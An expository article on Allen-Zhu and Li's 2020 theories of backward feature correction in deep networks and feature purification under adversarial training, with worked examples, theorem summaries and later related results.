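# Allen-Zhu and Li on how deep networks learn layered features and why adversarial examples arise

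## What the two papers set out to explain

Backward feature correction and feature purification are two theoretical accounts of how the features inside a neural network change during training. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu of Microsoft Research and Yuanzhi Li of Carnegie Mellon University proposed both in 2020. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training means adjusting the weights until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. Engineers train networks very successfully, but it is much less clear why training works, and each paper addresses a different part of that question.

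In *Backward Feature Correction* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li asked how simple step-by-step training finds useful features in many layers at once. Their running example is ResNet, a family of image-recognition networks that can have more than a hundred layers and still learn a complicated classifier from relatively few examples. In the second paper, *Feature Purification* (2020), they asked why ordinary training produces networks that can classify new images almost perfectly but still go wrong when someone alters an image by an amount too small to notice. They also asked what the standard defence does to the weights to reduce this weakness.

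### Layers, neurons and features

An image network takes in a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each made of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. In symbols, a neuron with weight vector $w$ turns an input $x$ into $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, usually with a constant added inside the brackets. The most common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The theorems of the first paper use the square, $\sigma(z) = z^2$, because it makes the growing complexity of deeper layers easy to track. Without an activation function, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer of weighted sums.

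A feature is what a neuron responds to. In the early layers of an image network, features tend to be simple, such as edges or patches of colour, and in deeper layers they tend to be more elaborate. The purification paper uses the word more narrowly, for the neuron's incoming weight vector $w$. The two meanings are nearly the same for neurons that take the input directly, since these neurons respond most strongly to inputs that line up with their weights.

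The usual training method is stochastic gradient descent. It picks a few examples at random, measures the network's error on them, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce that error, and moves all the weights a small step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't assign a job to any particular layer. The third layer has to build on the second layer's features while those are still changing, and the second layer's updates depend on a half-trained third layer, so it is not obvious that training should succeed.

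Learning a complicated function in stages can be far easier than learning it all at once. A 32-by-32 colour image contains 3,072 numbers. A general polynomial of degree 8 in that many variables has about $2 \times 10^{23}$ terms of the highest degree, far too many to fit individually. But suppose the target was built in three stages, each of which squares weighted sums of the earlier results. Squaring three times gives degree 8, but each stage is only a quadratic function, with at most about 4.7 million quadratic terms. A learner that works stage by stage therefore has three manageable problems instead of one hopeless one. Allen-Zhu and Li use the term hierarchical learning for learning a complicated function as a composition of simpler functions that are themselves learned.

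A later stage can only build on correct intermediate results, but the lower layers at first get these slightly wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that training the higher layers corrects the errors in the lower ones, a process they call backward feature correction.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a small perturbation chosen to make the network err. In its plain-language account of the second paper, Microsoft Research gives the example of a panda photograph that a network labels a papillon dog after slight changes.

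A small change to an image can affect a network much more when it is chosen to match the network's weights than when it is random. For example, a neuron might add up the 3,072 numbers of a small image, each with a weight of plus or minus one. If every number shifts by 0.01 in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.55, but if each shift has the same sign as its weight, the total moves by 30.72. An attacker with access to the network can find such directions with the same gradient calculation that training uses, applied to the pixels rather than the weights. This arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why training would give a neuron such vulnerable weights when the task does not seem to require them.

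Adversarial training is the most successful of the early defences. At each step the algorithm first perturbs the training examples so as to make the current network err, and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. Written as an optimisation problem, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big],$$

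where $y$ is the correct label of $x$ and $\varepsilon$ is the largest perturbation the defender plans for. Ordinary training on unaltered examples, which the second paper calls clean training, is the special case $\varepsilon = 0$. The size of $\delta$ depends on the choice of ruler: some experiments cap the change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), others the overall length of the perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm).

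Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a given size. Experimenters can rarely check every perturbation, so they run a particular attack and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may cause more errors.

According to Microsoft Research, researchers disagreed about whether complexity hurts or helps a neural network's robustness to adversarial examples. Some thought that networks fit the data in such a convoluted way that every image has some small perturbation that drastically changes the output. Others thought that only complicated non-linear models could be robust at all. *Feature Purification* supports part of each view. It proves, for a certain kind of data, that clean training leaves a ReLU network vulnerable, but that adversarial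 training makes it robust to perturbations of a size that no linear model can withstand, even one with perfect accuracy on unaltered data. The paper traces the vulnerability to a small "dense mixture" that clean training leaves in each neuron's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li call the removal of this mixture purification.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

Both papers state their results for inputs made up of $d$ numbers and describe what happens as $d$ grows. A quantity is polynomial in $d$, written poly($d$), if it grows no faster than some fixed power of $d$. Theoretical computer scientists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time and the number of examples it needs are both polynomial. This standard is generous, since a running time of $d^{10}$ steps meets it, even though that is more than $10^{34}$ steps when $d = 3{,}072$.

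Here $o(1)$ means a quantity that shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows, and $\omega(1)$ means one that grows without bound, possibly very slowly. A quantity of size $d^{\omega(1)}$ therefore eventually exceeds every polynomial in $d$. The first paper uses "inefficient" to describe resource requirements that grow this fast.

The main theorem of *Backward Feature Correction* allows the number of layers to grow without bound, but only more slowly than $\log \log d$, where $d$ is the number of values in the input. With natural logarithms, $\log \log d$ is about 2.1 for a 32-by-32 colour image and about 2.6 for an input of a million numbers. The theorem therefore covers networks of any given depth if the input is large enough, but it does not describe a 110-layer ResNet applied to 32-by-32 images.

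### Why kernel theories fell short

Theorists already had many results on training neural networks by 2020. In Allen-Zhu and Li's reading these fell almost entirely into two groups, neither of which treated a network as a hierarchical learner. The first group dealt with two-layer networks, which have a single hidden layer between input and output. Such a network has no deeper hidden layer that could build on the features of the first, so the question about depth never comes up. (The main theorem of *Feature Purification* is itself about a two-layer network. Its question needs features that change, but not many layers of them.)

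The second group handled deep networks by replacing them with kernel methods. A kernel method fits a weighted sum of features fixed in advance. In practice, it usually uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are, instead of listing the features. It predicts the label of a new input from that input's similarity to each training example.

The link to neural networks comes from a standard approximation. If training moves the weights only slightly from their random starting values $\theta_0$, the network is close to

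$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + (\theta - \theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of features, which are the entries of the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$. The random initialization fixes these features, and training changes only their coefficients. The kernel defined by these features is called the neural tangent kernel. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a broad class of networks converges to this or a closely related kernel method as the layers become infinitely wide, which gives theorists a rare exact description of a large network.

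Fitting a weighted sum with squared error is attractive because every local minimum is also a global one. The error of a real deep network can have many local minima and ridges as a function of its weights, and proofs about gradient descent are hard even when the network has no activation functions. But in the weighted sum, the random starting weights determine the features. Some neural kernels have a layered formula, but Allen-Zhu and Li warn against confusing these with hierarchical learning, because the random starting weights fix in advance how each layer combines the one below.

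Researchers already had doubts about this approach. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) computed the tangent kernel exactly for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best version reached 77.43% accuracy, a record at the time for a pure kernel method, but kernels still trailed the corresponding networks by 5 to 6 percentage points. The paper concluded that theory built on the tangent kernel probably could not fully explain the success of neural networks.

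Allen-Zhu and Li made a broader comparison, which reflects the state of the field in 2020. They trained a 16-layer wide ResNet and a similar network with the nearly quadratic activation $z + 0.1z^2$, and compared the results with the best published results for kernel methods. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with a hundred classes.

| Method | Features change in training? | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Computing time (GPU hours) |
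|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet with ReLU | yes | 96.27% | 80.28% | 2.5 |
| Similar network, nearly quadratic | yes | 94.68% | 75.31% | 3 |
| Best neural kernel (compositional) | no | 89.8% | 68.2% | about 1,000 |
| Neural tangent kernel | no | 81.40% (88.36% with random preprocessing) | not given | about 1,000 |

The second row shows how networks with quadratic activations, the kind the paper's theorems cover, compare with the networks people use. On CIFAR-10 they come close. However, the tested networks only loosely match those in the theorems. A purely quadratic activation made training unstable, so the authors kept a linear term and also changed the order of some operations.

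Only part of the gap between networks and kernels probably comes from the kernels' fixed features. The network figures are the best of ten runs. More importantly, the 89.8% comes from *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020), where a simple network trained with only mirror images as extra data reached 93%, against 90% for the matching kernel. That network reached 96% only when the researchers also randomly cropped the training images and blanked out patches of them. So perhaps half of the six-point gap in the table comes from extra variants of the training images, which take little added computation for a network but a prohibitive amount for a kernel. According to *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), the time for kernel regression grows with the cube of the number of examples and the memory with its square, so doubling the data multiplies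 the time by eight. This is a practical handicap of kernels, separate from their fixed features.

The first paper proves that fixed features are inadequate in principle by constructing a class of functions that a deep network can learn in polynomial time but no kernel method can. A difference of a few points in accuracy on photographs could not show this.

### Publication and common ground

The first paper appeared as an arXiv preprint in January 2020 and went through several revisions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) published it at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) as a one-page abstract, with "(Hierarchical)" added to the subtitle. They also made their claim slightly more modest, changing their description of backward feature correction from "the key" to understanding deep learning in the preprint's abstract to "a key" in the conference version.

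Li presented the second paper on 16 March 2020, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *2019-2020 Seminars* page. It appeared on arXiv that May, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2021) published it at the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS 2021), which met in February 2022.

The two papers study different networks and different problems, but both show that small changes to features during training can have large effects. In the first, a lower layer needs only a slight correction because its features are already nearly right, but without that correction their errors would pass upward and limit everything built on them. In the second, adversarial training makes a fragile network robust by changing each neuron's weights by a proportion that tends to zero as $d$ grows.

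Tangent-kernel theory, like both of Allen-Zhu and Li's accounts, depends on small changes to the weights. In tangent-kernel theory, the change is small compared with the random starting weights, so the features stay essentially random. In Allen-Zhu and Li's accounts, the weights first move far from their random start, and the small change that matters adjusts features that training has already largely built.

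## Backward feature correction: how training higher layers improves lower ones

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate their mechanism with a small target function of four inputs:

$$G^\star(x) = x_1^4 + x_2^4 + a\big((x_1^4 + x_3)^2 + (x_2^4 + x_4)^2\big).$$

They assume only that $a$ is small; the numbers below use $a = 0.1$. The network learning this function has two trainable layers. The lower layer receives the squares of the inputs and outputs squares of weighted sums of them, so it can reach degree 4. The higher layer squares weighted sums of the lower layer's outputs and the raw inputs, so it can reach degree 8. The network adds the outputs of both layers, after multiplying the higher layer's by $a$. Ideally, the lower layer would learn $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$, and the higher layer would combine these with $x_3$ and $x_4$ to produce the rest.

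### The cycle of correction

Suppose the lower layer trains alone at first. It can't produce the degree-8 part of the target, but it can reduce the total error a little by approximating that part with degree-4 terms. For some input distributions, its best fit is therefore something like $(x_1^2 + a x_3^2)^2 + (x_2^2 + a x_4^2)^2$ instead of $x_1^4 + x_2^4$. The unwanted terms in $x_3^2$ and $x_4^2$ are a form of over-fitting. This over-fitting is of order $a$ because the part of the target that causes it is of order $a$.

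Now the higher layer starts to train too. Because it has to use the contaminated feature, it produces $a((x_1^2 + a x_3^2)^2 + x_3)^2$ instead of $a(x_1^4 + x_3)^2$. The error inside the brackets is of order $a$, and the factor $a$ in front shrinks it further, so the higher layer misses its part of the target by only about $a^2$.

This helps the lower layer because gradient descent responds to the residual, the difference between the target and the whole network's output. The higher layer has now removed most of the misleading term from the residual, so the lower layer's contamination falls from order $a$ to order $a^2$. The higher layer then receives a cleaner feature and fits its own part better, and the cycle repeats.

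The table covers the half of the target that involves $x_1$ and $x_3$, at $x_1 = x_3 = 1$. Its numbers are based on the simplifying assumption that each cycle multiplies the contamination by exactly 0.1.

| Weight on $x_3^2$ in the lower feature | Lower feature (should be 1) | Higher layer's contribution (should be 0.4) | Higher layer's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.488 | 0.088 |
| 0.01 | 1.020 | 0.408 | 0.008 |
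| 0.001 | 1.002 | 0.4008 | 0.0008 |

Layer-by-layer training freezes each layer before starting on the next, so it would leave the lower feature at 1.21. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the improvement mainly to this subtraction, and much less to error signals that travel down through the higher layer's weights.

### Features that the next layer can use

The toy example has another difficulty, which this cycle doesn't fix. The lower layer might fit $x_1^4 + x_2^4$ perfectly and still be useless to the higher layer. For example, the two neurons

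$$u = \tfrac15(x_1^2 + 2x_2^2)^2, \qquad v = \tfrac15(2x_1^2 - x_2^2)^2$$

add up to exactly $x_1^4 + x_2^4$. But the higher layer needs $x_1^4$ by itself, so that it can add $x_3$ before squaring. Both neurons also contain the cross term $x_1^2x_2^2$, which cancels only if the higher layer adds $u$ and $v$ in equal amounts, and that just gives $x_1^4 + x_2^4$ again.

Allen-Zhu and Li remedy this by giving the lower layer more neurons than the target needs, with random starting weights. They show that the neurons then take the form $(b_i x_1^2 + c_i x_2^2)^2$, where the coefficients behave like independent random numbers. Each neuron is a different mixture of $x_1^4$, $x_1^2x_2^2$ and $x_2^4$, so three neurons are generally enough to recover any of these terms. For example, if the third neuron is $w = (x_1^2 + x_2^2)^2$, then $x_1^4 = -u + \tfrac23 v + \tfrac23 w$. The extra neurons thus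 give the next layer a richer set of features, whereas theorists usually add them to make the current layer easier to train.

### The two main theorems

The theorems extend the example to $L$ layers. The target is a network in which each layer squares weighted sums of earlier layers' outputs, so layer $\ell$ has degree $2^\ell$. Layer 1 only squares the inputs, so the trainable layers start at 2. The target's output is a sum of the trainable layers' outputs, with weights $\alpha_2 = 1 > \alpha_3 > \dots > \alpha_L$. The learner has the same form but more neurons. Both networks have skip connections, which carry an early layer's output past the layers in between. The target's weight matrices must not stretch or shrink any direction too much. The inputs can follow a standard Gaussian distribution or certain mixtures of Gaussians.

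Theorem 1 applies when the depth grows more slowly than $\log\log d$. It guarantees that a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$, for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 0.99. The running time and the number of examples are polynomial in $d/\varepsilon$. The learner can't reach high accuracy by ignoring the top layer, because $\alpha_L$ is at least $1/\sqrt d$. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove versions for two-class classification and for labels that the target network matches only approximately.

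Theorem 2 describes the correction itself. Write $S^\star_{\ell'}$ for the target's features at layer $\ell'$ and $S_{\ell'}$ for the learner's. If the learner has trained its layers up to $\ell$ and reached an overall error of $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|S^\star_{\ell'}(x) - U S_{\ell'}(x)\big\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2 + \varepsilon^2}{\alpha_{\ell'}^2},$$

where $U$ is a rotation (or reflection), which the next layer can undo, and $\lesssim$ hides constant factors. The important term is $\alpha_{\ell+1}$, the weight of the first layer that has not yet trained. Each time another layer joins in, this weight gets smaller, and the bound tightens for every layer below.

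Suppose a four-layer target has $\alpha_2 = 1$, $\alpha_3 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_4 = 0.01$. While some layers remain untrained, $\varepsilon$ can't fall far below $\alpha_{\ell+1}$, so the table gives orders of magnitude.

| Squared error in the features of | Training up to layer 2 | Training up to layer 3 | Training all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | $\varepsilon^2$ |
| Layer 3 | – | 0.01 | $100\,\varepsilon^2$ |
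| Layer 4 | – | – | $10{,}000\,\varepsilon^2$ |

### How the proof works

The proof is by induction. Suppose the overall error is $\varepsilon$ and the features of each layer $\ell'$ up to layer $\ell$ are accurate to within $\varepsilon/\alpha_{\ell'}$. Layer $\ell+1$ builds on these features and inherits their errors, but its contribution to the output carries the smaller weight $\alpha_{\ell+1}$. The inherited error in the output is therefore about $\varepsilon\,\alpha_{\ell+1}/\alpha_\ell$, which is less than $\varepsilon$.

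Training can then reduce the overall error to some smaller value $\hat\varepsilon$. Once layer $\ell+1$'s contribution is accurate to within about $\hat\varepsilon$, the lower layers' combined contribution must be about as accurate, and the features of each lower layer $\ell'$ become accurate to within $\hat\varepsilon/\alpha_{\ell'}$. If each layer's weight is a tenth of the previous layer's, a round can cut the error by up to a factor of ten.

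Most of the technical work goes into showing that every layer is right when the total error is small. This isn't automatic, since a lower layer could make a degree-4 error that a higher layer cancels. Allen-Zhu and Li start with the terms of highest degree, which only the newest layer can produce. They compare the coefficients of these terms, use them to infer the weights, and then move to the lower degrees. The highest-degree terms leave some of the weights ambiguous, and the skip connections supply the extra terms needed to determine them. The conclusion holds only for networks that this training procedure reaches, since other networks could fit the target equally well with quite different features.

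### What other methods can and cannot do

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that any kernel method needs $d^{\Omega(2^L)}$ examples or time to learn these targets, where $\Omega(2^L)$ means at least a constant multiple of $2^L$. This holds even if the allowed error is $d^{-0.01}$, which is about 0.92 when $d = 3{,}072$. Because its features are fixed, a kernel method essentially has to allow for every high-degree product of the inputs, whether or not the target uses it. In one place the paper gives the exponent for the number of examples as $2^{L-1}$, which for $L = 3$ and $d = 3{,}072$ would mean about $9 \times 10^{13}$ examples, ignoring constants.

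Allen-Zhu and Li prove no such bound for layer-by-layer training, or for repeatedly applying a kernel method and feeding each round's output into the next. In the conference abstract, they write only that they "do not know" any simpler algorithm that learns these targets in polynomial time.

Allen-Zhu and Li give reasons to doubt that these methods would work. With a fixed number of kernel rounds, at least one round has to learn a polynomial of ever-growing degree in many variables. With a growing number of rounds, each one passes its uncorrected errors to the next. They explain how a natural method goes wrong, but they don't prove that every method of this kind must fail. The paper therefore shows that backward correction is enough for efficient learning of these targets, but not that it is necessary.

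An earlier result by Allen-Zhu and Li shows where learning stops without correction. In 2019 they proved that a three-layer ResNet can learn targets of the form $F(x) + a\,G(F(x))$, but they guaranteed learning $F$ only to within an error of order $a$. This leaves an overall error of order $a^2$, or about 0.01 when $a = 0.1$. They later pointed out that two rounds of a kernel method do just as well. The first round learns an approximate $F$, and the second uses it as an extra input. The 2019 theorem also needed an output with many components, which revealed $F(x)$ almost directly, whereas in the newer theorem the output is a single number and the features stay hidden.

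### How restrictive the assumptions are

The information gap is the requirement that each layer contributes much less than the one before. Theorem 1 requires $\alpha_{\ell+1}/\alpha_\ell \le d^{-1/C^\ell}$, where $C$ is a whole number of at least 3. With $C = 3$ and $d = 3{,}072$, layer 3 can have up to 41% of layer 2's weight, and layer 4 up to 74% of layer 3's. These limits are mild, but the ratios must tend to zero as $d$ grows.

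Allen-Zhu and Li defend the gap assumption by interpreting it in terms of classification, where $\alpha_\ell$ is roughly the accuracy that layer $\ell$ adds. The gap then means that relatively few examples need a deep network, which they argue is natural for photographs. They also cite their 2019 experiments, in which networks failed to learn hierarchically without the gap even though a matching target network had generated the labels, so the gap probably matters for training itself and not only for the proof.

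The limit on width is much harder to meet. In the main-text version of Theorem 1, layer $\ell$ of the target can have at most $d^{1/C^{\ell + C_1}}$ neurons, where $C_1$ is at least 2 and $C$ is larger than $C_1$. Even with the smallest allowed constants, layer 2 can have only $d^{1/81}$ neurons. A target with two neurons in that layer, like the toy example, would need inputs of at least $2^{81}$ numbers, or about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$. The paper's informal overview mentions widths of about $d^{1/2^\ell}$, which would allow seven neurons there when $d = 3{,}072$, and the appendix contains a more general theorem. Still, Theorem 1 describes what happens as $d$ tends to infinity, and its constants don't describe networks of practical size.

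The depth limit is also far from practice. Allen-Zhu and Li justify it as a way to keep the target's output from becoming too large. If each layer can stretch its input by a factor $\kappa$, the output can grow like $\kappa^{2^L}$, which is about $10^{308}$ for $\kappa = 2$ and ten layers. The limit thus comes largely from using the square as the activation function. ReLU doesn't raise the degree this way, but the proof doesn't cover it.

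The training procedure also differs from plain SGD in several ways:

- It unlocks the layers in stages, adding each one when the error falls below a set threshold. The lower layers keep training, which is the difference from layer-by-layer training. Allen-Zhu and Li say that staging only simplifies the analysis, because higher layers don't learn complicated signals until the lower ones are good enough anyway.
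- It gives each layer a warm start with a singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to approximate a large matrix by a simpler one. This happens once per layer and leaves most of the error in place, so SGD still has to do essentially all of the learning.
- It keeps a wide version of each layer for training and a narrow version that passes features upward. Penalty terms, called distillation regularisers, make the two versions agree. They act on each layer separately, so they can't carry corrections between layers.

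These answers make it credible that the corrections come from gradient descent and not from the added components. They don't show that plain SGD would find the same features, and the proof does need some of those components. Without the narrow versions, for example, an error of 0.0001 at one step could become an error of 0.01 in the weights.

### Later theory of hierarchical learning

Several proofs from 2023 to 2026 show that gradient descent can learn hierarchical functions without an information gap or backward correction when the targets, or training labels, give the lower layers a good enough signal from the start.

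*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) studies targets of the form $g(p(x))$, where $p$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ in $d$ inputs and $g$ is a polynomial of degree $q$ in one variable. Wang, Nichani and Lee proved that a three-layer network trained one layer at a time needs about $d^k$ examples, while kernel methods need about $d^{kq}$. For $k = q = 3$ and $d = 40$, that is about 64,000 examples for the network and $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ for kernel methods. When they trained all the layers together in simulations with up to 40 inputs, roughly $d^3$ examples were still enough.

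The lower layer avoids serious contamination here because $p$ is a sum of many independent pieces, so its value is close to Gaussian. The best degree-$k$ approximation to the whole target is then almost a multiple of $p$, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. Training the lower layer alone therefore finds nearly the right feature, and the next stage only has to fit a function of one variable. Wang and colleagues don't need the composed part of the target to be small, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li need its weight to vanish as $d$ grows. However, Wang and colleagues require exactly Gaussian inputs and a single hidden feature. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials of Multiple Nonlinear Features with Three-Layer Networks* (2024) extends the approach to several features.

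Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, explain the benefit of depth as a step-by-step reduction in dimension. In one of their examples, the target depends on $d$ Gaussian inputs only through $\sqrt d$ directions, which it combines into a single number. A three-layer network needs about $d^{1.5}$ examples to learn this target, while a kernel method needs about $d^2$ to learn just the simplest part. At $d = 10{,}000$, that is about a million examples for the network and a hundred million for the kernel method. Their full proof covers three layers trained in sequence, and they tested joint training only in simulations.

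For much deeper networks, Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proved that layer-by-layer SGD on residual networks can learn hierarchies of any depth up to a polynomial in the problem size. The training data must include labels for the intermediate levels, such as "curved line" and "leaf", as well as the final category, although the algorithm needn't know which label belongs to which level. Daniely argues that people supply many such labels in practice, for instance in text and images on the internet. Errors shrink in this model too, but in the opposite direction from backward feature correction. Once the network predicts a label correctly, later layers keep refining the prediction until the next level can build on it, while the earlier layers stay fixed.

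Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, removed the need for intermediate labels for one family of tree-structured data. In this data, a label expands into $s$ symbols according to one of $m$ rules, each symbol expands the same way, and the result after $L$ levels is the input. They proved that a deep convolutional network trained layer by layer can recover the label from about $m^L$ examples. Earlier researchers had conjectured that shallow networks need about $m^{s^L}$, which remains unproven. With $s = 2$, $m = 4$ and $L = 5$, the two numbers are about a thousand and $2 \times 10^{19}$.

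Ren and colleagues also identify when layer-by-layer training is enough. The output must correlate with the lower-level parts of the target, the lower layers must learn features that later layers can reuse, and the signal must be "clean", so that the lower layers don't over-fit to the higher-level parts. In their reading, Allen-Zhu and Li's targets lack only the clean signal, which is why learning them requires backward correction and a "highly specialized" algorithm. On this reading, backward correction matters where higher-level structure contaminates what the lower layers learn, which is a narrower role than being "a key" to deep learning in general. Ren and colleagues leave combining backward correction with their own method to future work.

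## Dense mixtures and feature purification: what ordinary training leaves behind

Ordinary training removes the errors that backward feature correction deals with, but it adds the errors described in *Feature Purification*, and training longer does not remove them.

### Sparse inputs and a two-layer network

Allen-Zhu and Li assume that each input combines a few patterns from a large dictionary:

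$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

The columns $M_1, \dots, M_d$ of the matrix $M$ are the patterns, $d$ perpendicular unit vectors. The hidden vector $z$ lists how much of each pattern the input contains, and $\xi$ is noise. Only about $k$ of the $d$ entries of $z$ are nonzero, where $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt d$. These entries have sizes between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1, and are negative as often as positive. Researchers have long used this sparse coding model for images, text and speech. The label is $y = \text{sign}(w^\star \cdot z)$, where the entries of $w^\star$ all have similar sizes, so no pattern matters much more than another.

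The network has slightly more than $d$ neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \big[\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x - b) - \text{ReLU}(-w_i \cdot x - b)\big].$$

A neuron contributes nothing unless $|w_i \cdot x|$ exceeds the threshold $b$. (The proof also adds a little random noise before each ReLU, to smooth its corner.)

One simple and good solution gives each direction $M_j$ its own neuron, pointing exactly along it, with a threshold of $1/(2\sqrt k)$, half the smallest active entry. The Gaussian part of the noise can have a larger norm than the signal, but it spreads over all $d$ directions and is too weak in any one of them to pass the threshold. The network therefore adds up only the patterns that are present. It is accurate and robust, and in this setting a robust network also minimises the ordinary training loss, so the loss alone doesn't explain why gradient descent finds a different solution.

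### How the mixture forms

At random initialization, every neuron overlaps slightly with every direction. A small share of neurons have one squared overlap above $2.02\,\sigma_0^2 \log d$ and all the others below $2.01\,\sigma_0^2 \log d$, where $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the initial weights. This half-percent gap is enough to determine which direction such a neuron learns. If its largest overlap is with $M_j$, it responds more readily to inputs containing $M_j$, so gradient steps add more of $M_j$ to it, while a rising threshold cuts out its weaker responses. Allen-Zhu and Li call this winning a lottery ticket, and show that every direction has at least one winning neuron. Accuracy stays near 50% throughout this phase.

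In the next phase the loss starts to fall. Each neuron keeps its direction, but it also picks up something else. While the mixtures are small, the part of a gradient step that points along $Mw^\star = \sum_j w^\star_j M_j$ is roughly proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell' \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{neuron } i \text{ responds}) \cdot |w^\star \cdot z|\,\big],$$

where $\ell'$ is a positive factor that is largest for inputs the network gets wrong. The absolute value appears because the label $y$ always has the same sign as $w^\star \cdot z$. Nothing in this expression can be negative, so the loss keeps pushing each neuron towards $Mw^\star$, a direction that contains every pattern in the dictionary.

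A rough count explains how much of it accumulates. The neuron for $M_j$ responds mainly to inputs that contain $M_j$. Any other given pattern appears in only about a fraction $k/d$ of those inputs, so it builds up about $k/d$ times as fast. Up to scale, the neuron becomes

$$w_i \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\frac kd\right) \sum_{j' \neq j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'},$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The sum is the dense mixture.

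Gradient descent adds the mixture because a small step along $Mw^\star$ reduces the error at that moment, whether or not the direction helps the finished classifier. With heavy noise, a linear classifier that relies on $Mw^\star$ can't classify even unaltered inputs well. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the mixtures would appear even if training started from the pure neurons $w_i = M_i$. Clean training then leaves them in place, because they hardly respond to natural inputs.

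### A worked example

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, let $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $k = 100$, with active entries of size 0.1, every $w^\star_j = 1$, one neuron per direction, a threshold of 0.05 and no noise. The mixture then has a weight of $k/d = 0.0001$ in each direction and a total length of 0.1, compared with 1 for the main part of the neuron.

On a clean input, a neuron whose pattern is present receives $\pm 0.1$, of which $\pm 0.05$ passes the threshold. A hundred such terms with random signs typically add up to about 0.5 in magnitude. The mixture adds about 0.0001 to each neuron's input, which is too little to activate the other 999,900 neurons. The hundred active neurons therefore shift the output by about 0.01.

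A perturbation of length 0.1 along the dense direction, with the sign that works against the label, changes each entry of $z$ by only 0.0001. But a mixture adds up a million of these changes, each with a weight of 0.0001, and so moves its neuron's input by 0.01. Across a hundred responding neurons, these input changes add up to 1.

| Classifier | Typical output on a clean input | Length of the dense perturbation | Shift in the output |
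|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with mixtures | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| Pure neurons | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Linear classifier | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

The pure network is still vulnerable to some attacks of length 0.1. An attacker who knows which hundred patterns an input contains can put the whole perturbation into those patterns' directions and shift the output by 1, whether or not the network contains mixtures. With these numbers, purification defeats an attack that requires only the label, but reduces the damage from the best possible attack by only about 30%.

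The dense attack is stronger than the tailored one by a factor of about $k^{1.5}/\sqrt d$, which equals 1 here. The main theorems use $k = d^{0.36}$, which makes the factor $d^{0.04}$, and this grows slowly with $d$. The data model allows $k$ almost up to $\sqrt d$, where the factor approaches $d^{1/4}$, or about 30 for a million dimensions.

### What the theorems guarantee

Allen-Zhu and Li prove three main results for $k = d^{0.36}$ and a number of training examples polynomial in $d$. Theorem 5.1 covers clean training with step size $\eta$, from about $d^{1.01}/\eta$ steps up to $d^{\log d}/\eta$. Throughout that period the network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but it misclassifies nearly all of them after the perturbation

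$$\delta = -\tau\, y\, \frac{Mw^\star}{\|Mw^\star\|},$$

for any length $\tau$ of at least $k^{-(0.5 + 10c)}$, where $c$ is a small constant. The result holds with unlimited data and with a penalty on large weights, so over-fitting can't be the cause.

Theorem 5.2 is the exact version of the formula for $w_i$. Each neuron has a bounded number of main directions, and the number of neurons with exactly one is at least a constant multiple of $d$. The average weight in the remaining directions is $k/d$, up to a factor of $d^{c}$ with $c$ at most 0.001.

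Theorem 5.3 covers adversarial training that starts from the clean-trained network. The attack can be the fast gradient method, which takes a single gradient step of length $\tau$ on the input, away from the correct label. Unlike natural inputs, these perturbed inputs correlate with the mixtures, so gradient descent now shrinks the mixtures. After about $k^{2+c}/\eta$ further steps, the network classifies nearly all inputs correctly under *any* perturbation of length up to $\tau$, for $\tau$ at most $k^{-(0.5+c)}$. Clean training fails for some $\tau$ in this range. The summed squared change in the weights is a fraction $o(1)$ of their summed squared length. In the worked example, removing the mixtures entirely would be a change of about 1%.

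The theorem also covers other attack algorithms, but for those it guarantees robustness only against the attack used in training. Training with a weak attack might leave some of the mixtures in place. Even for the fast gradient method, Allen-Zhu and Li don't work out the final weights exactly. They infer from the network's robustness that the mixtures are gone, or at least no longer affect the output.

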